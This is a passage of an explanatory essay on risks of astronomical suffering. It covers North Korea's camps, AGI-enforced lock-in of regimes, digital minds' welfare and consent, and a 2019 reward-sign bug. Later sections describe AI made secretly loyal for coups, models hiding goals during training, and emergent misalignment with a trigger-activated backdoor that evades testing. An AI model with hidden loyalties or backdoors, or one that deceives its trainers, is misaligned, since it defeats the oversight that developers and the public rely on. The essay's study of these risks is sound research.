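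The interrogations are torture even under the UN's narrow definition, because officials inflict severe pain to get confessions. The exception for lawful sanctions doesn't apply, since the suspects have not been convicted. North Korea has never joined the Convention against Torture, but it joined an older UN treaty that also bans torture. Hunger in the camps is harder to classify because many North Koreans outside them are hungry too, but the commissioners found that officials also starved prisoners on purpose, to punish and control them.

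### Why other countries have not closed them

The Korean War killed more than two million people between 1950 and 1953 and left the border roughly where it had been. Seoul is about fifty kilometres from that border, within range of North Korean artillery. South Korea's economy is more than fifty times as large as the North's, but North Korea has had nuclear weapons since 2006. An invasion to free 100,000 prisoners could easily kill far more people, including the prisoners, than it saved, so proportionality counts against a war to close the camps as well as against the camps.

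Countries could do more without going to war. Kirby's commission recommended that the Security Council refer North Korea to the International Criminal Court, but the Council has never done so, and China and Russia can veto any attempt. China also sends back North Koreans who escape across the border, including hundreds since 2023. The toughest sanctions target the weapons programme, and OHCHR says they have contributed to the country's food shortages. At summits with Kim Jong Un in 2018 and 2019, foreign leaders discussed families separated by the war but no other human rights issues.

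Respect for sovereignty also discourages intervention. Governments generally accept that they shouldn't invade a country over what happens inside its borders, and the world is probably safer for it, because a right to invade countries with cruel governments would be easy to abuse. In 2005 they agreed on an exception for crimes against humanity, but invoking it requires the Security Council's approval.

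Foreign powers that ended mass atrocities in the past mostly intervened for other reasons. The Allies did not go to war with Germany to close its concentration camps. Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979 after repeated attacks on Vietnamese territory. Many governments condemned the invasion and let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. A regime that tortures only its own people and threatens terrible retaliation against invaders may face little risk of being overthrown from abroad.

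### How dictatorships have ended

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control every part of life, could last for ever. He thought the main obstacle had been succession. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, but Stalin's successors soon released most of his prisoners, and Mao's gave up much of his programme. The example of free and prosperous countries abroad also encouraged later leaders to reform. Caplan therefore worried most about a totalitarian world government, which would have no such neighbours. He guessed there was a 5% chance that one would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

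A dictator's death usually doesn't end the regime. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. North Korea's regime has survived two such deaths, with power passing from Kim Il Sung to his son and then to his grandson, Kim Jong Un. In 2012 Kim Jong Un promised that people would not have to tighten their belts again. Within a year or so he had begun purging officials, and by the end of the decade, according to OHCHR, the government controlled people's lives more completely than it had for decades. Still, each succession gives a regime a chance to change course, and that chance would be lost if the ruler never aged.

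In September 2025, a live microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and living to 150 as they walked to a military parade with Kim Jong Un. Nobody can yet stop ageing, and a dictator who didn't age could still be killed by his own bodyguards.

Machines that never refuse an order may matter more to Kim Jong Un than long life, because a ruler can fall when his soldiers stop obeying him. In Romania in 1989, the army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu was dead within days. Officials also disobey in smaller ways, such as by taking bribes. North Koreans caught with foreign films could often pay to avoid punishment, and OHCHR observes that less corruption would leave people with fewer ways to travel, find work or avoid harsh treatment. Bribes would not work on an automated police force. OHCHR already attributes some of the harsher enforcement against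 foreign media to better surveillance technology. Surveillance can also protect people. Former detainees told OHCHR that some detention centres now have cameras and that guards had become slightly less violent, though complaining about guards was still dangerous.

### Lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examined what has made institutions unstable in the past, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, rebellion, and changes in technology or society that favour new values. They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the mental work humans do, could remove most of these causes. If it did, an institution could pursue the same goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

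For a regime to rule permanently, its founders' values must first survive intact. Human institutions drift because each generation understands its instructions a little differently, but computers can copy a digital file exactly and repair damage by comparing copies. Suppose a regime keeps ten copies of the AI system that interprets its founders' wishes, each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the regime replaces lost copies annually. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in any given year is one in 10^20. But a war or a shared software fault could destroy them together, so the regime would also have to spread its copies widely and vary their design.

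Someone must then carry out the instructions. AI systems that shared the founders' goals could do this in place of officials with their own ambitions, and could consult the stored system when something unexpected happened. In *Is there anything we can do*, MacAskill compares such consultation to summoning the dead framers of the American constitution to explain what they meant, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. Finally, the institution has to prevent rebellion and invasion, which is easiest if it already controls the world or if defence is much easier than attack.

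Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that such stability would be feasible, not that it would be good or that anyone will choose it. Their weakest assumption is that people will learn to make AI systems that reliably share their goals. If people don't, a dictator's machines might overthrow him, or they might enforce a mistaken version of his wishes for a million years, which might be no better for his prisoners.

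A regime could make its rule permanent in stages. MacAskill (2025) calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. Suppose a world government can be sure of keeping power for only ten years. If in that time it develops surveillance that will secure it for another thirty, and in those thirty a treatment that stops its leaders ageing, it may never face a serious challenge. The idea is plausible, but it assumes that new technology keeps favouring those in power, whereas printing and radio have helped both governments and rebels.

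*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) is partly MacAskill's reply to people who think that the effects of anything we do now, apart from preventing extinction, will eventually fade. He argues that several developments could make such effects last, including institutions enforced by AGI, the concentration of power among a few people, the settlement of space, and people who don't die. He adds that people could design new kinds of beings or alter their own minds, so a ruler might produce subjects who never wanted to rebel. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he says he is "not very confident" these things will happen, but thinks them likely enough to be worth preparing for.

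A small group would first have to gain that much power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make this much easier, because plotters who once had to win over thousands of soldiers and officials could use machines instead. A head of state might order an automated army to obey only him. An AI company's chief executive might make its systems secretly loyal to him, and they would stay loyal after the government bought them. Or a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a coup.

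*Here Are The Pathways* calls the danger highly neglected and notes that researchers have done little empirical work on it. It discusses audits for hidden loyalties. An audit might catch a treacherous executive, but it wouldn't help against a government that openly demanded obedience to its leader. Davidson and his co-authors also recommend building AI systems that refuse to help with coups and giving more than one institution access to the most capable systems.

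### Sadists and fanatics

Permanent rule would not have to be cruel. Much of North Korea's violence exists to prevent rebellion, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would need less of it. He would also need less forced labour if machines did the work. He might stop torturing people, unless he wanted them to suffer for some other reason.

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann's 2020 essay on malevolent actors concerns leaders with strong traits of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends). They thought Hitler, Stalin and Mao fitted this description. People with these traits often seek power and are good at getting it, and some of them enjoy cruelty. Althaus and Baumann suggested developing tests that candidates for powerful positions couldn't fake. Such tests might help a democracy or a company choose its leaders, but they wouldn't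 stop someone who takes power with an army, and a government could misuse them to disqualify its opponents.

Althaus later wrote an essay with other colleagues about ideological fanatics, who are certain they have the truth, divide the world into good and evil people, and will use any means against the evil ones. (The survey on hell in an earlier section comes from this essay.) A fanatic need not be a sadist, and may die for his cause. Althaus and his colleagues think this devotion makes fanatics harder to bargain with than selfish dictators. A selfish dictator might close his camps for enough money, but someone who believes that heretics ought to suffer would see the offer as a temptation to do wrong. Many people with sadistic impulses wish they didn't have them, whereas fanatics tend to be proud of their hatred.

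Their main historical evidence is a list of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800. They judged that fanaticism was a major cause of eight, including the Holocaust, Stalin's and Mao's killings, and the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, whose leader believed he was Jesus's younger brother. The other two were the First World War and King Leopold's rule of the Congo. The researchers had found 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total, and the top ten accounted for 68% of those deaths. In a wider analysis of events that killed more than half a million people, they attributed 69% of the deaths to fanatics.

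They counted only intentional mass killing, because they expect intentions to matter more as technology gives people more control over what happens. This excluded about 30 million deaths in the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in famines in British India. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse. For three older events, including the Taiping Rebellion, they also included deaths from disease and hunger because the records were poor.

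The researchers acknowledge that they aren't historians and many of these decisions are debatable. For example, they split the Second World War into three entries, though they say merging them would not change the result. If they had adjusted for population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the list and reduced the eight to seven. A bigger problem is that fanaticism only had to be among the most important causes, so the count doesn't establish how many of these atrocities would have happened without it. Deaths are also an imperfect guide to suffering. North Korea is far from the top ten, although Althaus and his colleagues think most of its 26 million people live in misery.

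### Ideology or unequal power

One critic replied that people don't need an ideology to commit atrocities. The Mongols conquered much of Asia because they had found a very effective way of fighting, and Europeans took the Americas, Australia and much of Africa because they had better weapons. On this view, people mostly use ideology as an excuse, and the best protection is to make sure potential victims can fight back. But the critic accepted that ideology was to blame for useless and self-destructive killing such as Stalin's Great Purge.

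The Mongol conquests, most of the Atlantic slave trade and the conquest of the Americas all happened before 1800, so the list leaves out the critic's best examples. A list that went back to 1200 might look quite different.

Althaus answered that costly wars are more likely between powers of similar strength. When the United States was by far the strongest country, from about 1990 to 2015, there were few wars between states. He concluded that the values of whoever holds power matter most. This reply is good on war but weaker on oppression. North Korea is at peace, yet its prison guards can do almost anything to prisoners because the prisoners can't fight back. The critic added that even a kind ruler's values may change, which is a strong reason to spread power widely when nobody can be sure what a future ruler will want.

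A sociologist objected that people who think of themselves as rational and liberal also support massacres. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people with American encouragement. Althaus agreed that this was one of the worst atrocities of the century, but blamed fanatical anti-communism, which he regards as a betrayal of liberal principles. He may be right, but if liberals who support a massacre always count as fanatics, no massacre could be evidence against his theory. He argues more convincingly that free newspapers, courts and elections make it easier for a country to discover and correct its crimes.

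### One percent of a settled universe

Spreading power among many independent states would make a single permanent tyranny less likely, but each state could run its own camps. The three countries whose governments Althaus and his colleagues considered clearly fanatical (North Korea, Iran and Afghanistan) had about 2% of the world's population and produced about 0.5% of its output. They think a similar arrangement could continue in space, with a fanatical regime permanently holding perhaps 1% of the places people can reach.

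Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 future people. If such a regime ruled 1% of them and imprisoned one in 250 of its subjects, as North Korea did in 2014, its camps would hold 4 × 10^23 people over time, about three trillion times the number of humans who have ever lived. Yet only one person in 25,000 across the whole civilisation would be a prisoner, and most of the others might never think about the camps.

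Their governments might also leave the camps alone for the same reasons governments do now. If defence is much easier than attack in space, a small regime could hold off far stronger neighbours, and it could threaten to harm its prisoners or other people if anyone tried to intervene. (The section on threats between AI systems discusses this danger further.) A rescue fleet might also take thousands of years to arrive.

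Althaus and his colleagues suggest that the most important rule in any agreement about settling space would be a ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any being that can feel. Unlike the Convention against Torture, the ban would apply to private torturers and protect animals and perhaps digital minds. It would be much easier to enforce if governments agreed on it before settlers left, while a regime that refused was still within reach and had no territory in space to defend.

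## Minds run on computers

A ban on inflicting extreme suffering would be hard to enforce if the victims were minds running on a computer. Satellites can photograph North Korea's camps, but a data centre running suffering minds would look much like any other from outside. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that someone could create, imprison, mistreat and kill digital minds without anyone else seeing it. They suggest something like child protective services for digital minds. The inspectors could themselves be digital minds, with full access to a private computer, who would report whether a crime was taking place and then forget everything else they had seen.

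Most owners of such computers would probably want work done, not cruelty. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that exact copies of software are quick and easy to make wherever there is hardware to run them, so one competent digital worker could soon be copied a million times. They also expect economic pressure to delete old versions often, because a replacement can start work at once, whereas a human takes nine months to be born and years more to become useful. Competition could push wages down to the cost of running the hardware. If the work were frightening or painful, the suffering would be incidental, and the owner might never find out.

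The number of digital minds could become very large. If a trillion of them ran at the speed of a human brain, then every three and a half years they would together live through as many years as all humans have lived so far. If most of them were miserable, a few thousand years of this would probably amount to astronomical suffering.

### The student in "Lena"

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British writer qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about a computer file containing a scan of Miguel Acevedo's brain. Acevedo is a graduate student who volunteers to be scanned in 2031. Most people's scans wake up disoriented and then panic, but his wakes up cheerful and eager to help, so it is in high demand. American courts rule that he has no right to control the file. He comes to regard the scan as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted. By the time of the article,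 the copies have lived for a combined 152 billion years, or about ten times as long counting illegal ones. The larger figure is more than two-fifths of all the years real humans have lived.

In *Lena by qntm (2021)*, an online discussion, a reader complained that other people were arguing about the technology when the story is about slavery, labour rights, and how bland jargon can hide torture. The same reader found it odd that most scans in the story need a "cooperation protocol" every time they start, when a company could run the protocol once and save the result. That would make exploitation cheaper, because an owner would have to break a worker's will only once and could then make a million copies that all remembered it.

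### Predictions that might feel pain

People might also create digital minds by accident. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then destroys the simulations. He called this kind of harm "mind crime".

Arbital's *Mindcrime* compares modelling a person to modelling an aeroplane. A rough model of an aeroplane needs only its shape, mass and engine power. A model good enough for engineers has to calculate how air flows over the wings, and the more accurate it becomes, the more it resembles a detailed simulation of a flight. Similarly, the most accurate model of a person might have to reproduce so much of their thinking that the model became conscious. A system choosing among a thousand ways to tell a woman that her son has died might then put a thousand conscious simulations of her through hearing the news.

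The argument's weak step is its assumption that good predictions need that much detail. Astronomers can predict an eclipse without simulating the Moon's rocks, and a woman can predict how her husband will react to a broken vase without creating a second mind like his. Shortcuts also usually take less computation. The argument is more convincing when someone wants to study the details themselves, as in the simulations of evolution that DiGiovanni lists among possible causes of s-risks.

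A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, thought an AI that ran such simulations only until it understood they were wrong would still be a qualified success, because the later benefits would be much larger. This is another case of offsetting, since the simulated people would get none of those benefits.

In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Bradford Saad estimates that if technological progress continues for another century, there is about a 60% chance that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible. If they do, he sees about a 40% chance that people will run thousands of them without realising the minds are conscious, a 60% chance that people will run thousands deliberately, and a 25% chance that neither will happen. (These add up to more than 100% because the first two could both happen.) Multiplying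 the figures gives a 45% chance of conscious simulations on that scale, and a 24% chance that people run them unwittingly. These are one philosopher's guesses, and they don't include an estimate of how many of the minds would suffer.

### Whether a computer can have experiences

All of this assumes that a computer can feel something. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) assumes that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced a brain's processes in enough detail, for instance at the level of individual neurons. Bostrom described this assumption as widely accepted.

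The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a mind run on a computer could have experiences. Suppose surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that sent exactly the same signals. She would go on talking and behaving as before. If her experiences were gone by the end, they must have either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded gradually while she insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible.

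John Searle, another philosopher, replied to arguments of this kind that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated calculator does add, so the question is whether pain is more like rain or addition. Integrated information theory, one of the main scientific theories of consciousness, holds that experience depends on a system's physical structure. Its supporters conclude that an ordinary computer would feel almost nothing even if it simulated a brain perfectly. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it allows two systems with the same abilities to differ in how conscious they are. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive.

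In a 2020 survey, about 36% of philosophers of mind favoured functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. It was the most popular view but fell well short of a majority.

Even if computers can have experiences, it is hard to tell whether a particular program does. A chatbot may say it is in pain because it learned from text written by people who were in pain. A company can also train it to deny having feelings, whether or not it has any.

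A brain emulation would be a more convincing case, but nobody is close to emulating a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. Researchers published a map of the 302 neurons of a tiny worm in 1986, and they still can't reproduce all its behaviour in software. In 2024 scientists published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and a simplified working model based on it. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of this kind controlling a simulated fly that could walk and groom itself, though its engineers had to supply much of the connection between brain and body. Another team has simulated a mouse's cortex, with about ten million neurons, on a Japanese supercomputer, but they built it from general data about mice, so it doesn't contain any particular mouse's memories.

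### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in early 2025 about computers with subjective experience. The questions covered only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly things can go for them. The median estimates were 90% that such computers are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one.

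| By the end of | Median probability that a digital mind exists |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The experts thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital mind to be an AI system built with machine learning, as today's chatbots are. One expert noted that the Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, did not achieve its most ambitious aims. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040, the median expert expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of its arrival.

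Caviola and Saad warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably more likely to take part in their survey. But a larger survey of AI researchers, which Caviola helped run, also found a median estimate of 2050 for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. A random sample of the American public gave much the same answer, which could mean that the researchers don't know much more about this than anyone else.

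### The Nuremberg Code

In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted sixteen people, most of them doctors, for crimes that included freezing concentration camp prisoners and infecting them with malaria in experiments. Their judgment set out ten conditions for experiments on humans, which became known as the Nuremberg Code. It has no legal force of its own, but later rules for medical research drew on it.

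Suppose a company wants to test a drug for chronic pain. It scans the brain of a volunteer, Ana, and runs the scan as a simulated patient with a damaged nerve.

The Code's first condition is voluntary consent. The subject must have the legal capacity to agree, understand what the experiment involves, and be free from force, deceit and pressure. Ana's copy would understand as well as Ana does, but the law might not recognise her as someone who can agree or refuse, and the company could switch her off if she said no. The company could also restart her from the same saved file and ask again, with small changes each time. If she would agree one time in a hundred, depending on her mood and the company's wording, 300 restarts would give it a 95% chance of getting at least one yes. The copy that agreed might never learn that others had refused.

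The Code also says that an experiment should avoid all unnecessary suffering. Testing a painkiller may require some pain, but the company, unlike a hospital, might be able to simulate the nerve without the parts of the brain that make pain unpleasant. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think there may be fewer excuses for harming digital minds than for harming humans or animals. They also hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. If the inputs are identical, the second run will give the same result, so repeating the test for visiting investors would cause more suffering without producing new information.

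Another condition is that the risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. Experiments on humans are fairly small, partly because volunteers are scarce. If copies cost almost nothing, the company could try 10,000 versions of the drug on 1,000 copies each and leave every copy in pain for a day, causing ten million days of pain in total. If the drug then spared a million people one day of similar pain each, the test would have caused ten times as much pain as it prevented.

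Finally, the subject must be free to stop when continuing seems impossible. A copy running much faster than her supervisor would need a switch that worked automatically, because she might otherwise experience years of waiting before he read her request. The company also must not be allowed to restore her to the moment before the pain began and start again, because then quitting would not free her. Unlike a human volunteer, who can go home, she would need someone to pay to keep her running after she quit, and she might be too frightened to quit if it meant deletion.

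The Nuremberg Code requires experiments on humans to build on the results of animal experiments, so it protects humans partly by passing the risk to beings that cannot consent. This makes the Code awkward to extend to digital minds. Future regulators could easily treat simulated people the way the Code treats animals and require companies to test drugs on them first.

### Minds built to agree

A company could avoid arguments with Ana's copy by designing a mind that always agrees. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a large animal bred to want to be eaten comes to the table and recommends its own shoulder. One diner is horrified, and another answers that eating it is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

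The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended building robots that love doing laundry. He argues that nobody chooses their basic desires, since ours come from genes and upbringing, so a robot that enjoys its work is no worse off because someone designed it to. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reply that a machine with a mind as rich as ours should have self-respect and the freedom to work out its own values, which a designer of cheerful servants would deliberately leave out.

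Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give AI systems particular motives, but they say that a system capable of informed consent shouldn't have to work without giving it. They add that consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it. We should therefore try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

If a robot really enjoys laundry, it is hard to say what harm anyone has done to it. If another robot hates laundry but its designers made it agree to do it, its agreement is evidence only that the design worked. But the two robots might behave identically.

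Consent can also be misleading even when nobody has tampered with anyone's mind. Suppose a company scans a thousand people and asks each copy to do a horrible job. If 999 refuse and the company makes a million copies of the one who agreed, every worker will have consented to a job that almost everyone refused. Bostrom and Shulman fear that demand for unusually compliant minds could create an enormous exploited underclass in this way.

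### Consenting for a copy

The company might argue that Ana's copy is bound by her consent because she agreed to the experiment before the scan. People do make decisions for their future selves, such as when they agree to a painful operation, but the patient who wakes up in pain also benefits from it. After the scan, Ana goes home with her fee, while the copy wakes up in the laboratory with a damaged nerve.

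Before the scan, Ana has some reason to protect the copy, since she may expect to wake up as either the original or the copy. Afterwards they are separate people who share a past, and she has no more right to consent for the copy than for a twin sister. Her earlier agreement could perhaps justify waking the copy and asking her again, but it couldn't justify ignoring her answer.

The same reasoning limits what Acevedo may do in "Lena". The courts were wrong to let strangers use his scan as they liked, but if a cheerful copy wanted to go on living, he would have no right to have it deleted either.

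### What companies and governments have done

In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for dealing with digital minds. They named only one leading AI company, Anthropic, that had publicly acknowledged that its line of work might produce such minds.

Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of its Claude models in April 2025. The next month it published its first welfare assessment of a model, Claude Opus 4, which examined what the model said about itself and which tasks it preferred. In August the company let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations with persistently abusive users, as a last resort. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status, but thought the measure was worth taking because it required few resources. In November it promised to keep the files of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists,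 even after retiring them.

A model's ability to end a conversation is a little like the Nuremberg Code's freedom to stop, but much narrower. Models can't use it to refuse training or leave dull work, and the user can immediately start a new conversation. Welfare assessments also face the problem of minds built to agree, because training produces both a model's statements and its choices. When asked in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 put its own chance of being conscious at 15 to 20%, but it is hard to know how much weight to give that estimate.

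Others in the industry think companies should not work on AI welfare. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that such work is premature and dangerous, and that companies should avoid building systems that merely seem conscious.

In the United States, Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems, animals and natural features such as rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems "nonsentient", though whether they are sentient is a scientific question that a law can't settle. Legal personhood doesn't depend on the ability to feel, since companies have it. A state could deny AI systems personhood and still make it a crime to torture one, just as cruelty laws already protect dogs, which are not legal persons.

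Supporters of legal protection disagree about where to start. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that an AI system deserves some moral consideration if it has at least a one in a thousand chance of being conscious, and that some systems may meet this threshold by 2030. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, mainly because they think systems with something to lose would be less dangerous to humans. One expert in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that people will grant AI systems rights unless people also benefit, and so thought this kind of approach more realistic.

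### Whether to create them at all

In 2021, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a government ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He fears an explosion of suffering in machines whose pain we might not recognise. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, 69% of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could have very good lives. An animal that stays in a fire can lose all its future offspring within seconds, but no meal or mating can add as many that quickly. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers designing digital minds wouldn't have to copy this imbalance, and could also leave out boredom, disease and ageing. Preventing such minds from existing might mean giving up an enormous amount of happiness.

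But their argument is about what engineers could do, and owners may have other priorities. A designer who can remove pain could also make it worse than anything an animal has felt. When Caviola and Saad asked how well digital minds will fare in their first ten years, the average answer was slightly positive, though a fifth of respondents expected more bad than good. If governments lifted Metzinger's ban in 2050, it would also only delay the good lives, not prevent them.

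The experts leaned towards a moratorium too, and only 8 of 65 thought one lasting until 2040 would be bad. Those against it worried that computers would keep improving during the pause, so that digital minds would arrive suddenly and in huge numbers when it ended. It would also be hard to decide what to ban. The median expert expected only 37% of digital minds to be created deliberately. A ban on deliberate attempts would miss the rest, but a ban on knowingly risking the creation of digital minds might stop much of the AI industry, including any company that admits its models could be conscious.

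Another objection is that concern for AI takes attention away from people and animals. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued in 2020 that talk of robot rights distracts from the harm that AI already does to people, such as the poorly paid workers who label its training data. There is also much stronger evidence of pain in hens and pigs, billions of which are kept in sheds, than in any chatbot. But this is a weak objection to letting a model end an abusive conversation, which requires almost no resources.

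Uncertainty about whether digital minds are conscious is a much better objection to giving them a share of scarce resources. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. Someone who simply maximised expected welfare, and who valued a good month equally for either kind of mind, would have to favour the digital minds if the chance that they were conscious was more than 1 in 120. Nobody knows how to tell a chance of one in a hundred from one in a thousand, so this approach could let people die in order to run programs that feel nothing.

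## A reversed reward signal and threats between AI systems

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model on human ratings when a bug reversed the reward signal, and the model learned to write what the raters liked least (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). The incident did no serious harm, but DiGiovanni cites it because a similar mistake in a much more powerful system might make that system cause suffering on purpose.

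### How the signal reversed

The model was a version of GPT-2 that had to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. Paid raters read a passage with four continuations and picked the best. The researchers told them to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The researchers then used the raters' choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how much raters would like any continuation. The language model wrote about two million continuations, and the training software kept adjusting the model to make high-scoring text more likely.

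Training on that score alone ruins the prose. In one test the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which scored well for happiness. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from natural English:

*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π*/*ρ*)

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *π* is the probability that the model in training gives the text, *ρ* is the probability that the original model gave it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The original model would almost never write gibberish, so *ρ* is tiny for gibberish and the penalty is large.

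Then someone reorganised the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing all of *R* would have turned the penalty into a bonus for gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals cancelled out. The model ended up seeking low ratings while staying close to ordinary English. Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Continuation | Rating | Penalty | Intended score | Everything reversed | Only the rating reversed |
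|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Explicit sentence | −4 | 1 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 20 | −21 | 21 | −19 |

The model learns to write whatever scores highest. Under the intended rule, that is the cheerful sentence. If everything is reversed, it is gibberish. In the last column, which shows what happened in 2019, it is the explicit sentence. The model continued opening passages with sexually explicit text, however innocent they were.

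The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a training run that was going wrong, an idea borrowed from Toyota, whose factory workers can pull a cord to stop the production line.

### Near misses

The bug produced offensive text rather than harmless gibberish because the language model wrote good English and the reward model predicted fairly accurately what raters disliked.

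The "near miss" argument extends this to much more capable systems. In this argument, an AI system that almost shares human values could cause more suffering than one with entirely different values. A system built to make as many paperclips as possible might kill everyone for the metal, but it would gain nothing by tormenting them. DiGiovanni expects systems with most possible goals to be indifferent to suffering in this way. But a system that almost shares human values must represent what people dread, and a small error could make it pursue that.

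On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives two examples. In one, which he calls a toy example and hopes is unrealistic, a cosmic ray or a misplaced minus sign makes a system minimise human values, and the system fills galaxies with torment. In the other, people ask a system to create as many happy minds as possible, but its definition of happiness is slightly wrong and it creates minds with depression or schizophrenia. The second future would contain far less suffering for its size, because the system isn't optimising for suffering.

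People make similar mistakes. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign described a fraudulent email as "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. The aide later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Tomasik points out that a garbled reply would have done no harm.

Tomasik's argument implies that making an AI system care about suffering could do more harm than good. Suppose the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. A system that prevented all of that suffering would remove one unit, while a reversed system would add almost a million. The expected harm would then outweigh the expected benefit if the chance of a reversal were greater than one in a million. Tomasik made up the figure of a millionth as an illustration, and he is undecided about whether the conclusion is right.

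He also doubts that near misses are the worst danger overall. A paperclip-maximizing AI might simulate people in agony if that helped its plans, whereas a system with slightly wrong values might at least avoid the worst kinds of torture.

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Yudkowsky recommends that early AI systems not contain a full description of human values. People training them could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". A system with a reversed reward signal might then kill everyone, but its training labels would not show which outcomes people consider worse than death. Yudkowsky admits that a system might still infer this from other information.

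### Whether anyone would notice

Many believe that people would notice a reversed system before it became dangerous. In an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one commenter gave odds of under one in a million that a system trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed. The commenter had made this mistake many times, and said such a system would probably fail to learn anything, as theirs had. Another commenter added that one reversed sign would produce the worst outcome only if everything else about the system worked almost perfectly.

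Others were less reassured. One replied that the error had already happened at a major company, and that more care might reduce the odds only about tenfold. Another asked whether a reversed system could hide its goal during training, and was told that people would notice the problem first because deception takes time to learn.

That answer works best for a system that starts out knowing nothing. OpenAI's model had already learned English before its reward training began, and companies still usually train models in that order. A very capable model might therefore already be able to deceive people when its reward training starts. But the researchers in 2019 could see what was wrong just by reading the output, and a developer who checks samples during training should catch such a crude error within hours.

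A smaller reversal happens when a rater's recorded choice is the opposite of what it should be. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes these flipped preferences as ubiquitous in human feedback. Scattered flips mostly make training less accurate, and would reverse the signal only if they outnumbered the correct choices.

### Harmful behaviour after narrow training

Training can also go wrong in a less obvious way. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, in one case saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original model's rate on those questions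 was 0%.

The same team's earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reports that the effect disappeared when the training examples presented the insecure code as material for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, so its apparent purpose seems to matter. In another experiment, the model wrote insecure code and gave hostile answers only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. A developer who didn't know the trigger could test such a model and find nothing wrong, which weakens the argument that people would notice.

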